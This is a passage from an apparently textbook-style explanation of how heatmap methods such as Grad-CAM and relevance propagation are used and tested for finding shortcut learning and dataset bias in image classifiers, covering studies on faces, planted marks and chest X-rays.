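where Aₖ is the map's value in a cell and ∂y/∂Aₖ is how fast the score rises with that value. The heat in each cell is then

heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

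In an invented example, a network has two feature maps of four cells each, one that responds to hair and one that responds to stethoscopes. The network averages each map, multiplies the hair average by 1.2 and the stethoscope average by 0.08, and adds the results to get the score for "doctor". Raising one hair cell by 1 raises the hair average by 0.25 and the score by 0.3, so the hair map's weight is 0.3. The same calculation gives the stethoscope map a weight of 0.02.

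| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair map | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stethoscope map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Heat for "doctor" | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

The bottom right cell has the highest value in either map but is almost cold in the heatmap, because the last layer gives the stethoscope so little weight. A detail that the network represents but hardly uses would look like this.

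The four heat values add up to the score, 1.9. Apart from a constant, the heat values always add up to the score in networks that average their maps and then take a weighted sum, as long as no cell is negative. In networks with more layers after the last feature maps, the heat is only an approximation.

Setting negative values to zero makes the heatmap clearer but removes some information. If the stethoscope's weight were −0.2, the bottom right cell would be −1, but the heatmap would show 0. The region would look unused even though covering it would raise the score by one point.

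The heatmap is also coarse. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, each covering at least 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which the heatmap missed the bicycles, probably because their frames were too thin. A heatmap could miss the tube of a stethoscope for the same reason.

Across 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's ranking of image regions had a correlation of 0.25 with the ranking from occlusion, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Guided backpropagation had a correlation of 0.17, so Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better, but not closely.

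### Doctors and nurses

The best-known use of Grad-CAM to find dataset bias comes from the same paper. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each label from a popular search engine. The network did well on held-out images from the search engine but scored only 82% in a later test.

The heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. The search results used for training were skewed, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. That makes about 195 male and 55 female doctors, and about 233 female and 17 male nurses. A rule based only on gender would therefore have been right on 85.5% of the training images, and would have mislabelled a male nurse as a doctor in only about 17 of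 them.

The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of images per label the same, and trained the network again. The retrained network scored 90% on what they call a more balanced test set. It correctly labelled two photographs of doctors that the first network had labelled as nurses, and the highlighted area of the heat map shifted from the face and hair to the white coat and stethoscope. In a photograph of a nurse that both networks labelled correctly, the highlighted area shifted from the face to the short sleeves.

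The errors, the gender shares and the heatmaps all point to the same shortcut, and changing the photographs seems to have reduced the network's reliance on it. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper doesn't give the number of test images or make clear whether both scores come from the same ones. If each test used 100 images, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

The heatmaps alone can't show that the network relied on gender, since a highlighted face could also mean that it used age or expression. The pattern of errors pointed to gender. Counting the men and women in the search results would have been enough to reveal the imbalance, but the heatmaps helped by indicating what to count.

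It is also doubtful that the second network had learned a core cue. Nurses use stethoscopes too, and people who aren't doctors wear white coats. Both cues may be further shortcuts that happened to work better on the test images. Because the heatmap highlighted the coat and the stethoscope together, these examples can't establish that the network used the smaller object at all.

### Images made to raise a score

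Researchers can study a whole model, rather than its answer to one photograph, by synthesising an image that scores highly for a chosen label. They start from random noise, calculate how each pixel affects the label's score, change all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeat, keeping the network's weights fixed. Without further constraints the result usually still looks like noise, so they also require neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs.

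In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used this method to generate images showing what one of their networks had learned about dumbbells. The dumbbells in the images had muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and his colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

This is the co-occurrence bias described earlier for skis and people, but here it can be seen without a list of the objects in the training photographs. The images suggest that an arm raises the score for "dumbbell", but they don't show how much the network depends on the arm. The network might still recognise a dumbbell on a rack, and testing that would require photographs of dumbbells on racks.

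The same technique works on parts of a network, and Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes later work that shows what individual neurons respond to. In a classifier of doctors and nurses, such images might reveal a neuron that responds to stethoscopes, even if the classifier's output hardly depends on that neuron.

### The tag on the horse photographs

A person has to examine heatmaps one photograph at a time, which limits how many they can check. If a shortcut appears in only some of the images, someone who checks twenty heatmaps may miss it or dismiss it as an oddity.

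Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found such a shortcut by sorting many heatmaps automatically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.) They studied a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in an image statistically and then weights them, for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag naming their source, and the classifier used the tag to recognise horses. It no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

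The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the label's score and divides it among the inputs to the model's last step in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 points and 1 point to a score of 4, they receive shares of 3 and 1. The method then divides each share in the same way, step by step, back to the pixels.

The researchers shrank the heatmaps to a small common size and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. A person then looked at examples from each group. Heatmaps of tagged photographs resembled one another because the heat was in the same place near the edge, away from the horse, so the algorithm brought together images that a person would otherwise have seen one at a time. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates this analysis with tools for browsing the groups.

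The method depends on the tag's position. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark that appears in different corners would probably end up in several groups. They avoid this by using a segmentation model to outline named parts of the image, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark", and recording the average heat in each part in a table. They tested this on horses and zebras from ImageNet, with watermarks in random corners of the zebra photographs. In one summary, the watermark had an average heat of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

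Hinns and Martens also examined two classifiers of human actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. One learned from photographs that showed each action in its typical setting, and the other from a more varied mixture. Across three actions and both classifiers, the person was the most influential part in only one of six cases, although the second classifier gave the person more weight for every action. However, someone usually has to name the parts, and if nobody thinks of "watermark", its heat may be counted under "grass" or "sky".

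### Comparing heatmaps for two labels

A classifier that answers several questions about a face can produce a heatmap for each. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, use the overlap between these maps to measure bias. They scale each map so that its cells add up to 1 and calculate

overlap = sum of (a × b) ÷ sum of ((a + b) / 2)²

where a and b are the two maps' values in the same cell. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no cell in common score 0. The second map can also be an outline of the object itself.

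The measure, the overlap between the heatmap and the bird, was first checked on Waterbirds. As the share of training birds on a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% and overlap fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Overlap fell along with accuracy, but not in proportion to it, contrary to the paper's claim. Accuracy lost 74% of its value, while overlap lost only 42%.

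By the formula, a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image scores 4f/(1 + 3f), where f is the share of the image that the object covers. If the object covers a quarter of the image, the score is 0.57, although only 25% of the heat lies on the object. A score of 0.42 therefore does not mean that 42% of the heat lay on the bird, and scores are easier to compare between models on the same images than to interpret alone.

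On the CelebA portraits, Serianni and colleagues compared the heatmap for each attribute with the heatmap for the collection's "male" label. "Wearing lipstick" had the highest overlap, 0.94. Its heatmap covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, which suggests that the network identified lipstick partly by recognising gender.

"Eyeglasses" also scored high, at 0.86, although glasses are only weakly correlated with gender in the network's answers. The researchers then trained separate gender classifiers on faces with and without glasses. On faces with glasses, the heat for gender moved to the mouth. The original network had therefore probably used different cues for gender and glasses in the same place, which a heatmap can't distinguish because it shows only location.

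Blond hair and wavy hair were about equally correlated with gender, but the heatmap for blond hair overlapped more with the gender heatmap (0.72 against 0.65). The researchers then changed the training set to vary each attribute's correlation with gender. The overlap for wavy hair followed the correlation closely, while the overlap for blond hair hardly changed. They suspect the cause is an unlabelled cue that goes with both blond hair and gender. However, eyebrows also show hair colour, so heat around the eyes need not come from gender.

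### Ranking regions, step by step

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, go further and test whether such a similarity is larger than chance. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks. On CelebA it works like this:

1. The audited network learns to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. A second network learns the same task from a nearly balanced set, with 2,500 images in three of the groups and 1,374 blond men. A third learns to recognise gender from that same balanced set.
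2. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from each network for each of 1,000 test images.
3. A grid divides every heatmap into regions. The program averages the heat in each region and ranks the regions from hottest to coldest.
4. For each network, the program takes each region's median rank over all test images. This leaves one list of ranks per network.
5. The program calculates how similar the audited network's list is to the gender network's list, after removing whatever the balanced network's list can explain.

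The last step uses a partial correlation. Write A for the audited network, G for the gender network and B for the balanced one, and r for the ordinary correlation between two lists. Then

partial correlation = (r(A,G) − r(A,B) × r(G,B)) ÷ √((1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(G,B)²))

Suppose A and G correlate at 0.6. If B correlates with them at 0.8 and 0.75, the numerator is 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0, so the balanced network explains all of the similarity. This could happen because all three networks rely on the middle of the photograph. If B correlates with each at only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.58, which suggests that the audited network shares something with the gender network that recognising hair colour doesn't require.

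To test whether chance could explain the result, the program shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong. This permutation test may overstate the significance of the result. ResNet-50's last feature map has only 49 cells for an image of this size, fewer than the number of regions in each grid, so neighbouring regions have similar heat. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, which makes strong correlations rarer than they would be between two unrelated smooth heatmaps.

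The partial correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-50 and 0.85 for another convolutional network, InceptionV3. More persuasively, it fell as the researchers added conflict images to the audited network's training set. It became negative on CelebA and fell towards zero on chest X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex. Achara and colleagues take this difference as a sign that gender cues are concentrated in parts of the face but spread across the X-rays.

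They then used the maps to change the networks' behaviour without retraining them, by weakening the final feature maps in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening them in regions linked to the task. For comparison, they repeated this with maps whose values they had moved elsewhere in the image.

| Worst-group accuracy | Unchanged | Region map applied | Displaced map applied |
|---|---|---|---|
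| ResNet-50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that the map found regions that mattered, because the displaced map produced almost no gain. The method helped much less with the X-rays, perhaps because the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, which appears in different places.

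OSCAR needs someone to name the suspected attribute, and the images have to line up so that the same region always shows the same part of the face or body. It also needs a balanced training set for the second network. Anyone who has such a set could often use the second network instead of the biased one, so OSCAR seems more useful for explaining a biased model than for replacing it.

### Several shortcuts in one collection

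A median over 1,000 images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them, just as a few heatmaps could have missed the horse tag. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlations separately for each image. This gives two maps per image, showing which regions support the similarity to the attribute network and which support the similarity to the balanced network. An algorithm then finds eight recurring patterns in these maps and estimates how strongly each image fits each pattern.

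In one CelebA pattern, a vision transformer misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, although its overall error rate was about 13%. Nine of the ten people were men and eight were blond, so most of the images were probably conflict images. The researchers displayed this pattern because it was one of the two, out of eight, with the most errors. In a fairer test, they estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by predicted risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

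A region's contribution to these maps is the product of two numbers, each measuring how far one network's ranking departs from what the reference network predicts. Two negative numbers give a positive product, so a region can also appear on the shortcut map because both networks ranked it *lower* than expected.

### When the relevant region stays cold

If a heatmap gives little weight to the detail that should determine the answer, the model may have ignored that detail. Selvaraju and colleagues give an example from a model that answered questions about images. When asked what a person was hitting, one version answered "tennis ball", but the heatmap highlighted the ball's surroundings and not the ball. Because the answer was right, accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

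A heat map can be cold over a detail the network used, because the detail may be too thin for the map to show or may count against the label. The next step is to cover the detail and compare the scores. For a stethoscope, this means covering it in many photographs, and separately covering patches of the same size elsewhere on the coat to measure the effect of the patch itself. If covering the stethoscope changes the score for "doctor" no more than covering the coat does, the network probably didn't use the stethoscope in those photographs.

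That conclusion can still be wrong if another cue makes up for the missing one. Suppose the score is the larger of two numbers, 4 points for the face and 4 for the stethoscope. Covering either leaves the score at 4, and covering both reduces it to 0, so testing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Covering the face first and then comparing the scores with and without the stethoscope avoids this mistake. If the scores are the same, the network doesn't use the stethoscope even when the face is covered.

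Covering part of the background may not reveal that a network relies on it. In the 2026 study, Achara and colleagues covered one-eighth of the image regions, choosing those that contributed most to the shortcut map and avoiding those most important to the task. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, this raised accuracy by 1.3 points, whereas covering random regions lowered it by 8.7 and covering the task regions lowered it by 26.5. The network still seemed to rely on the background, because the accuracy gap between its best and worst groups was about 26 points, slightly wider than before. Enough water or forest may have remained in the rest of the picture for the network to use.

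Even these tests don't show whether the network never received the detail, never learned it, or represents it without using it. As described earlier, a linear classifier trained on the network's internal numbers helps to distinguish the last two cases.

In the 2025 study, Achara and colleagues used that kind of classifier to recover gender from the networks trained on hair colour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for the biased ResNet-50 and 0.97 for the balanced one, although the balanced network did far better on its worst group. Both networks represented gender almost equally well but differed in how much they used it.

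## Testing visualisation methods on planted shortcuts

When a heatmap of an ordinary photograph highlights a face, researchers usually can't tell whether the heatmap is right, because they have no independent record of what the network relied on. A planted shortcut provides that record. Researchers train a network on images in which one class has an added mark, such as a small white square. They then check whether adding the mark to new images changes the network's answers. If it does, a good heatmap of a marked image should highlight the mark.

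### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this design to test whether heatmaps and similar tools could reveal a shortcut that an engineer didn't already suspect. They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to identify ten breeds of dog. In each task they altered the training images of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays) by adding a hospital's text tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background.

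To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they took images that had no mark and that the network assigned to other classes, added the mark, and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the chosen class ÷ all images tested

If 144 of 160 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network biased if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three marks.

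A high score shows that the mark usually decides the answer, but the network may also use other parts of the image. The "right" heatmap in these tests has heat only on the mark, so they may penalise one that correctly gives some heat to the bones.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of gradient map, but not Grad-CAM. Besides the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. They compared pictures with a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

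- **Known shortcut:** the biased network's heatmaps of marked images against the true location of the mark. A high value is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the biased network's heatmaps of unmarked images against the normal network's. A high value is bad, because the heatmaps then give no warning.
- **False alarm:** the normal network's heatmaps of marked images against the biased network's. A high value is bad, because the heatmaps then suggest a reliance that the normal network doesn't have.

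The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Heatmap | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

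All four methods located the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none located the blur. Someone looking at these heatmaps would have had little reason to suspect that the network relied on a blurred background.

False alarms are a problem even for the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps matched the tag's location slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71). A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, so the maps may highlight it whether or not the network uses it.

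Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal a shortcut that is unknown and missing from the image. The figures for the tag support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests, because by the researchers' own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean the two networks' heatmaps looked quite different even without the tag. But an engineer with only one network has no normal version to compare it with, and two normal networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much.

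### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but its heatmaps hardly differed between biased and normal networks. An older test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), suggests why. Adebayo and other colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and redrew the heatmaps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so a heatmap that stays the same can't show what the network learned in training.

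As Bacha and George (2025) summarise in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, some methods produced similar heatmaps after this change, or after training on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and similar methods are insensitive to the weights in a network's later layers. Guided backpropagation may therefore highlight a tag mainly because the tag has clear edges.

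The test can rule out a method but can't show that one is reliable. Plain gradient maps, for example, depend directly on the weights but still produced false alarms for the tag.

### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two tools that don't produce heatmaps. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly the network's score for a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a hospital tag. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the network's internal numbers, then checks whether moving those numbers towards the concept raises the score.

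TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no statistically significant difference between the biased and normal networks, so the results did not indicate that a concept was missing from the tests.

The other tool estimates how much each training image affected the network's answer to a test image. When the test image had the tag, the most influential training images tended to have it too. But to notice this, someone has to choose a tagged test image and recognise that the tag is what the images have in common. A standard quality measure for this tool is the share of influential images that come from the correct class. This share rose when the network was biased, so the measure could give false confidence.

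### What 200 people noticed

In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. One of two randomly assigned groups learned beforehand that the model might rely on a shortcut. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

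| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the biased model, and it did so only when they were given a warning. Influential training images didn't help people tell the models apart, since the median was 3 in every case.

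The paper is slightly too harsh in describing the tools as ineffective for people who received no warning. Heatmaps lowered the biased model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. The paper marks the lower rating as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people had become less sure of the model without rejecting it.

### Signals that people can't see

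Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the heatmaps might contain signs of a shortcut that people and similarity indexes miss. In a test with artificial heatmaps, the index used by Adebayo and colleagues scored pure noise at 0.965 for locating a known shortcut, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap.

Cardozo and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network behind it was biased. They planted a small square, a stripe or noise as a shortcut in images of simple computer-generated shapes. For each shortcut, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on new images and the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

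With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional scenes, compared with 50% for guessing. In the three-dimensional scenes, it was about as accurate on unmarked images from an unaffected class, whose heatmaps would look normal to people.

This shows that the heatmaps contain information about the shortcut, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to discover one. The classifier needed heatmaps from 70 networks with the same planted shortcut, so the researchers had to know the shortcut before they could train the classifier. The images were also much simpler than photographs or X-rays.

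### When the shortcut is missing from the image

A network that relies on a shortcut can make errors when the shortcut is missing. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. Without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. The Grad-CAM heatmap they show for one of these errors mainly highlights the sheep. Someone looking at it might conclude that the network had confused two similar animals.

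In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) reports what seems to be the opposite result. A small network learned to distinguish cats from automobiles using 300 photographs of each. Every training photograph of an automobile had a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner. A second network learned from the same photographs without the markers.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on marked images |
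|---|---|---|
| No markers | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Markers on automobiles | 63.0% | 98.0% |

For the network trained with markers, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was in the marker's corner in 92% of the clean images, which contained no marker. For plain gradient maps, the figure was 56%. For the network trained without markers, the hottest point was never in that corner, even in marked images.

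This is a single demonstration on very small photographs, in a textbook whose preface credits most of the writing to an AI model. It doesn't conflict with the sheep example, which is only one image and doesn't show how often that result occurs. The two results could also differ because networks can encode the same shortcut in different ways.

Suppose one network has a feature map that responds to white squares and adds 3 points to the score for "automobile". Another has a feature map that responds to empty corners and adds 3 points to the score for "cat". Both networks could give the same answers, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps would differ on a clean photograph. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight, and the map for white squares is zero everywhere, so the corner stays cold. The map for empty corners is active there, so the corner is hot in the heatmap for "cat". A cold corner therefore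 doesn't rule out that the absence of the square affected the answer.

Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training images instead. For each image, they calculated how a small change in every weight would affect the loss, which gives a list of gradients g. They then compared the test image with each training image:

influence = cos(g of the test image, g of the training image)

A value near 1 means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The gradient of this value with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

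The researchers checked the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They kept only the most influential 20% of a training image's pixels and trained the network on the result for one step. The average loss on the related test image fell by 0.08, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels. The heatmaps therefore highlighted pixels that mattered. However, the method requires access to the training images, which people who use a finished model often don't have.

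### Small details on a coarse grid

Finding Birchfield's marker is a much easier test than finding a stethoscope. The marker covered 2.4% of the image and always appeared in the same corner, while a stethoscope can cover less than 0.1% of an image and appear almost anywhere.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits its precision. Suppose a heatmap has 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide, and a stethoscope's tube is 4 pixels thick and 120 pixels long. The tube covers 480 pixels, but it passes through at least eight cells, which cover 2,048. Even if the heatmap highlighted exactly those cells, more than three quarters of the highlighted area would be coat or skin. The heatmap can't outline the tube, and it can't show whether the heat comes from the tube or from a name badge in the same cell.

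Gradient maps avoid this limit because they have a value for every pixel, but they produced false alarms in the tests with tags. Cropping the image around the detail before running the network would also give the detail more cells, though the network might respond differently to the crop.

### Leakage between parts

A finer grid would still leave a problem inside the network. Because a vision transformer's tokens exchange information, the token at a bird's wing may also contain information about its head. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this leakage. They averaged the tokens of one part, such as the wing, and trained a linear classifier to predict properties of each part from that average. They then calculated

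part specificity = score using the correct part − score using the other parts

where the scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wing's tokens contained only information about the wing, they should predict the wing's colour much better than the head's tokens do.

A low value could also arise because birds with black heads often have black wings. To distinguish this correlation from leakage, the researchers repeated the test with a barrier that stopped the parts from exchanging information at any layer. The barrier makes leakage impossible but doesn't change the correlations between the parts of real birds.

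| Network | Birds, no barrier | Birds, barrier | Faces, no barrier | Faces, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Without the barrier, the wrong part of a face was almost as useful as the right one for these four networks. The barrier raised specificity in every case, though only slightly for MAE on birds.

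Aniraj and colleagues also ran tests on chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined each finding. They checked whether the part of the image that most strongly predicted a finding touched its outline. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, it did in an average of 53% of cases without the barrier and 62% with it. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the figure rose from 40% to 90%, but all the figures for that finding are multiples of 10%, which suggests there were very few images.

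Without the barrier, the predictive part touched the outline in 79% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) but only 43% of cases of lung lesions, which are usually smaller. This doesn't establish that small findings are harder to locate, because any contact counted as a success, so a large finding was easier to hit by chance. Pleural effusion can cover much of a lung, yet the predictive part touched its outline in only 20% of cases.

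The study concerns methods that draw attention maps over a network's internal numbers, but the same caution probably applies to Grad-CAM, which also uses those numbers. If Grad-CAM highlights a stethoscope, the numbers at that position affected the answer. But if those numbers also contain information about the face, the network may not have used the stethoscope at all. Covering the stethoscope in the photograph avoids this problem because it removes the object before information can spread between positions in the network.

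### Training for better heatmaps

If a heatmap shows that a network uses the background, engineers can try to correct the network by penalising heat in the wrong place:

total loss = classification loss + λ × heatmap penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what the network relies on or only what the heatmap looks like. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted a coloured square, a matching kind of background or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

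The experiments compared penalties on the heatmap with methods that alter the training images. One penalty discouraged heat outside the clothing, and another pushed the heatmap to match the clothing's outline. Of the methods that altered the images, the most successful was adding images that showed only the clothing.

The heatmap penalties raised the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with a randomly assigned shortcut by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the clothing alone raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points, even though it improved the heatmaps less. The researchers chose λ to maximise accuracy on those test images, so the small gain from the heatmap penalties is, if anything, an overestimate.

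They also tested reliance more directly, with images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut:

object preference = accuracy with only the object − accuracy with only the shortcut

Training on the clothing alone gave the most reliable improvement when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. It worked less well for the colour cast, because the cast also covers the clothing and so stays in the image.

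How much the heatmaps improved also depended on the visualisation method. The penalties used plain gradient maps, and the gains carried over well to other gradient methods but less well to occlusion and other methods that alter the image. A network can therefore learn to produce heatmaps that look right without changing its decisions to match. The images were small and artificial, and penalties based on a better understanding of the task might do more.

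### From a heatmap to an edited image

In all these experiments, the researchers established what a network relied on by changing images and recording its answers. Heatmaps are more useful for deciding which changes to try. The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Make heatmaps for many images and for each label. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected shortcut and the label it supports. If a shortcut may be missing from the test images, look at the training images too.
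2. Turn anything suspicious into a specific hypothesis, such as "a hospital tag makes the network answer 'pre-puberty'".
3. Add the suspected cue to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and count how many answers change. Repeat this with a neutral patch of the same size as a control.
4. Where possible, compare the network's accuracy on images that show only the object with its accuracy on images that show only the suspected shortcut.

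If none of 30 edited images switches to the suspected label, the true switch rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence), which is about the limit that Adebayo and colleagues set for a normal network. With 300 edited images and no switches, the upper limit would be about 1%.

Editing images is still useful when the heatmaps look sensible, because a blur, a colour cast or a change in brightness has no clear location for a heatmap to highlight. Engineers can apply each one to a few hundred images and count how many of the model's answers change.

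## Cases from hospitals, wildlife cameras and robots

Researchers who plant a shortcut in training images know what to look for, but shortcuts in ordinary collections are unintended and may come from details such as which scanner a hospital bought. People usually discover them after training, when the model's accuracy falls in a new place or its errors have something in common. The best-documented cases come from chest X-rays.

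### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia mentioned only as a possibility.

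The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. About 91% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the higher score therefore has an AUC of

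(1 + 0.91 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.86

which agrees with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured on the test images. The table shows how the network did on images it had not seen in training, including some from a third system, in Indiana.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The 0.931 in the first row is misleading because many of the patient pairs used to calculate it compare a pneumonia patient at Mount Sinai with an NIH patient without pneumonia, and the network can rank those correctly from the hospital alone. That cue doesn't help when all the images come from one hospital. The network did about as well in Indiana as on Mount Sinai's images alone, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is not good evidence that it failed to cope with a new hospital.

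Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and they changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

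| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored better on the pooled test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that the imbalance made the network worse there, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and each of its figures has a margin of error of about 0.09. Still, this experiment tests the suspected cause by changing it, which a simple comparison between hospitals doesn't do.
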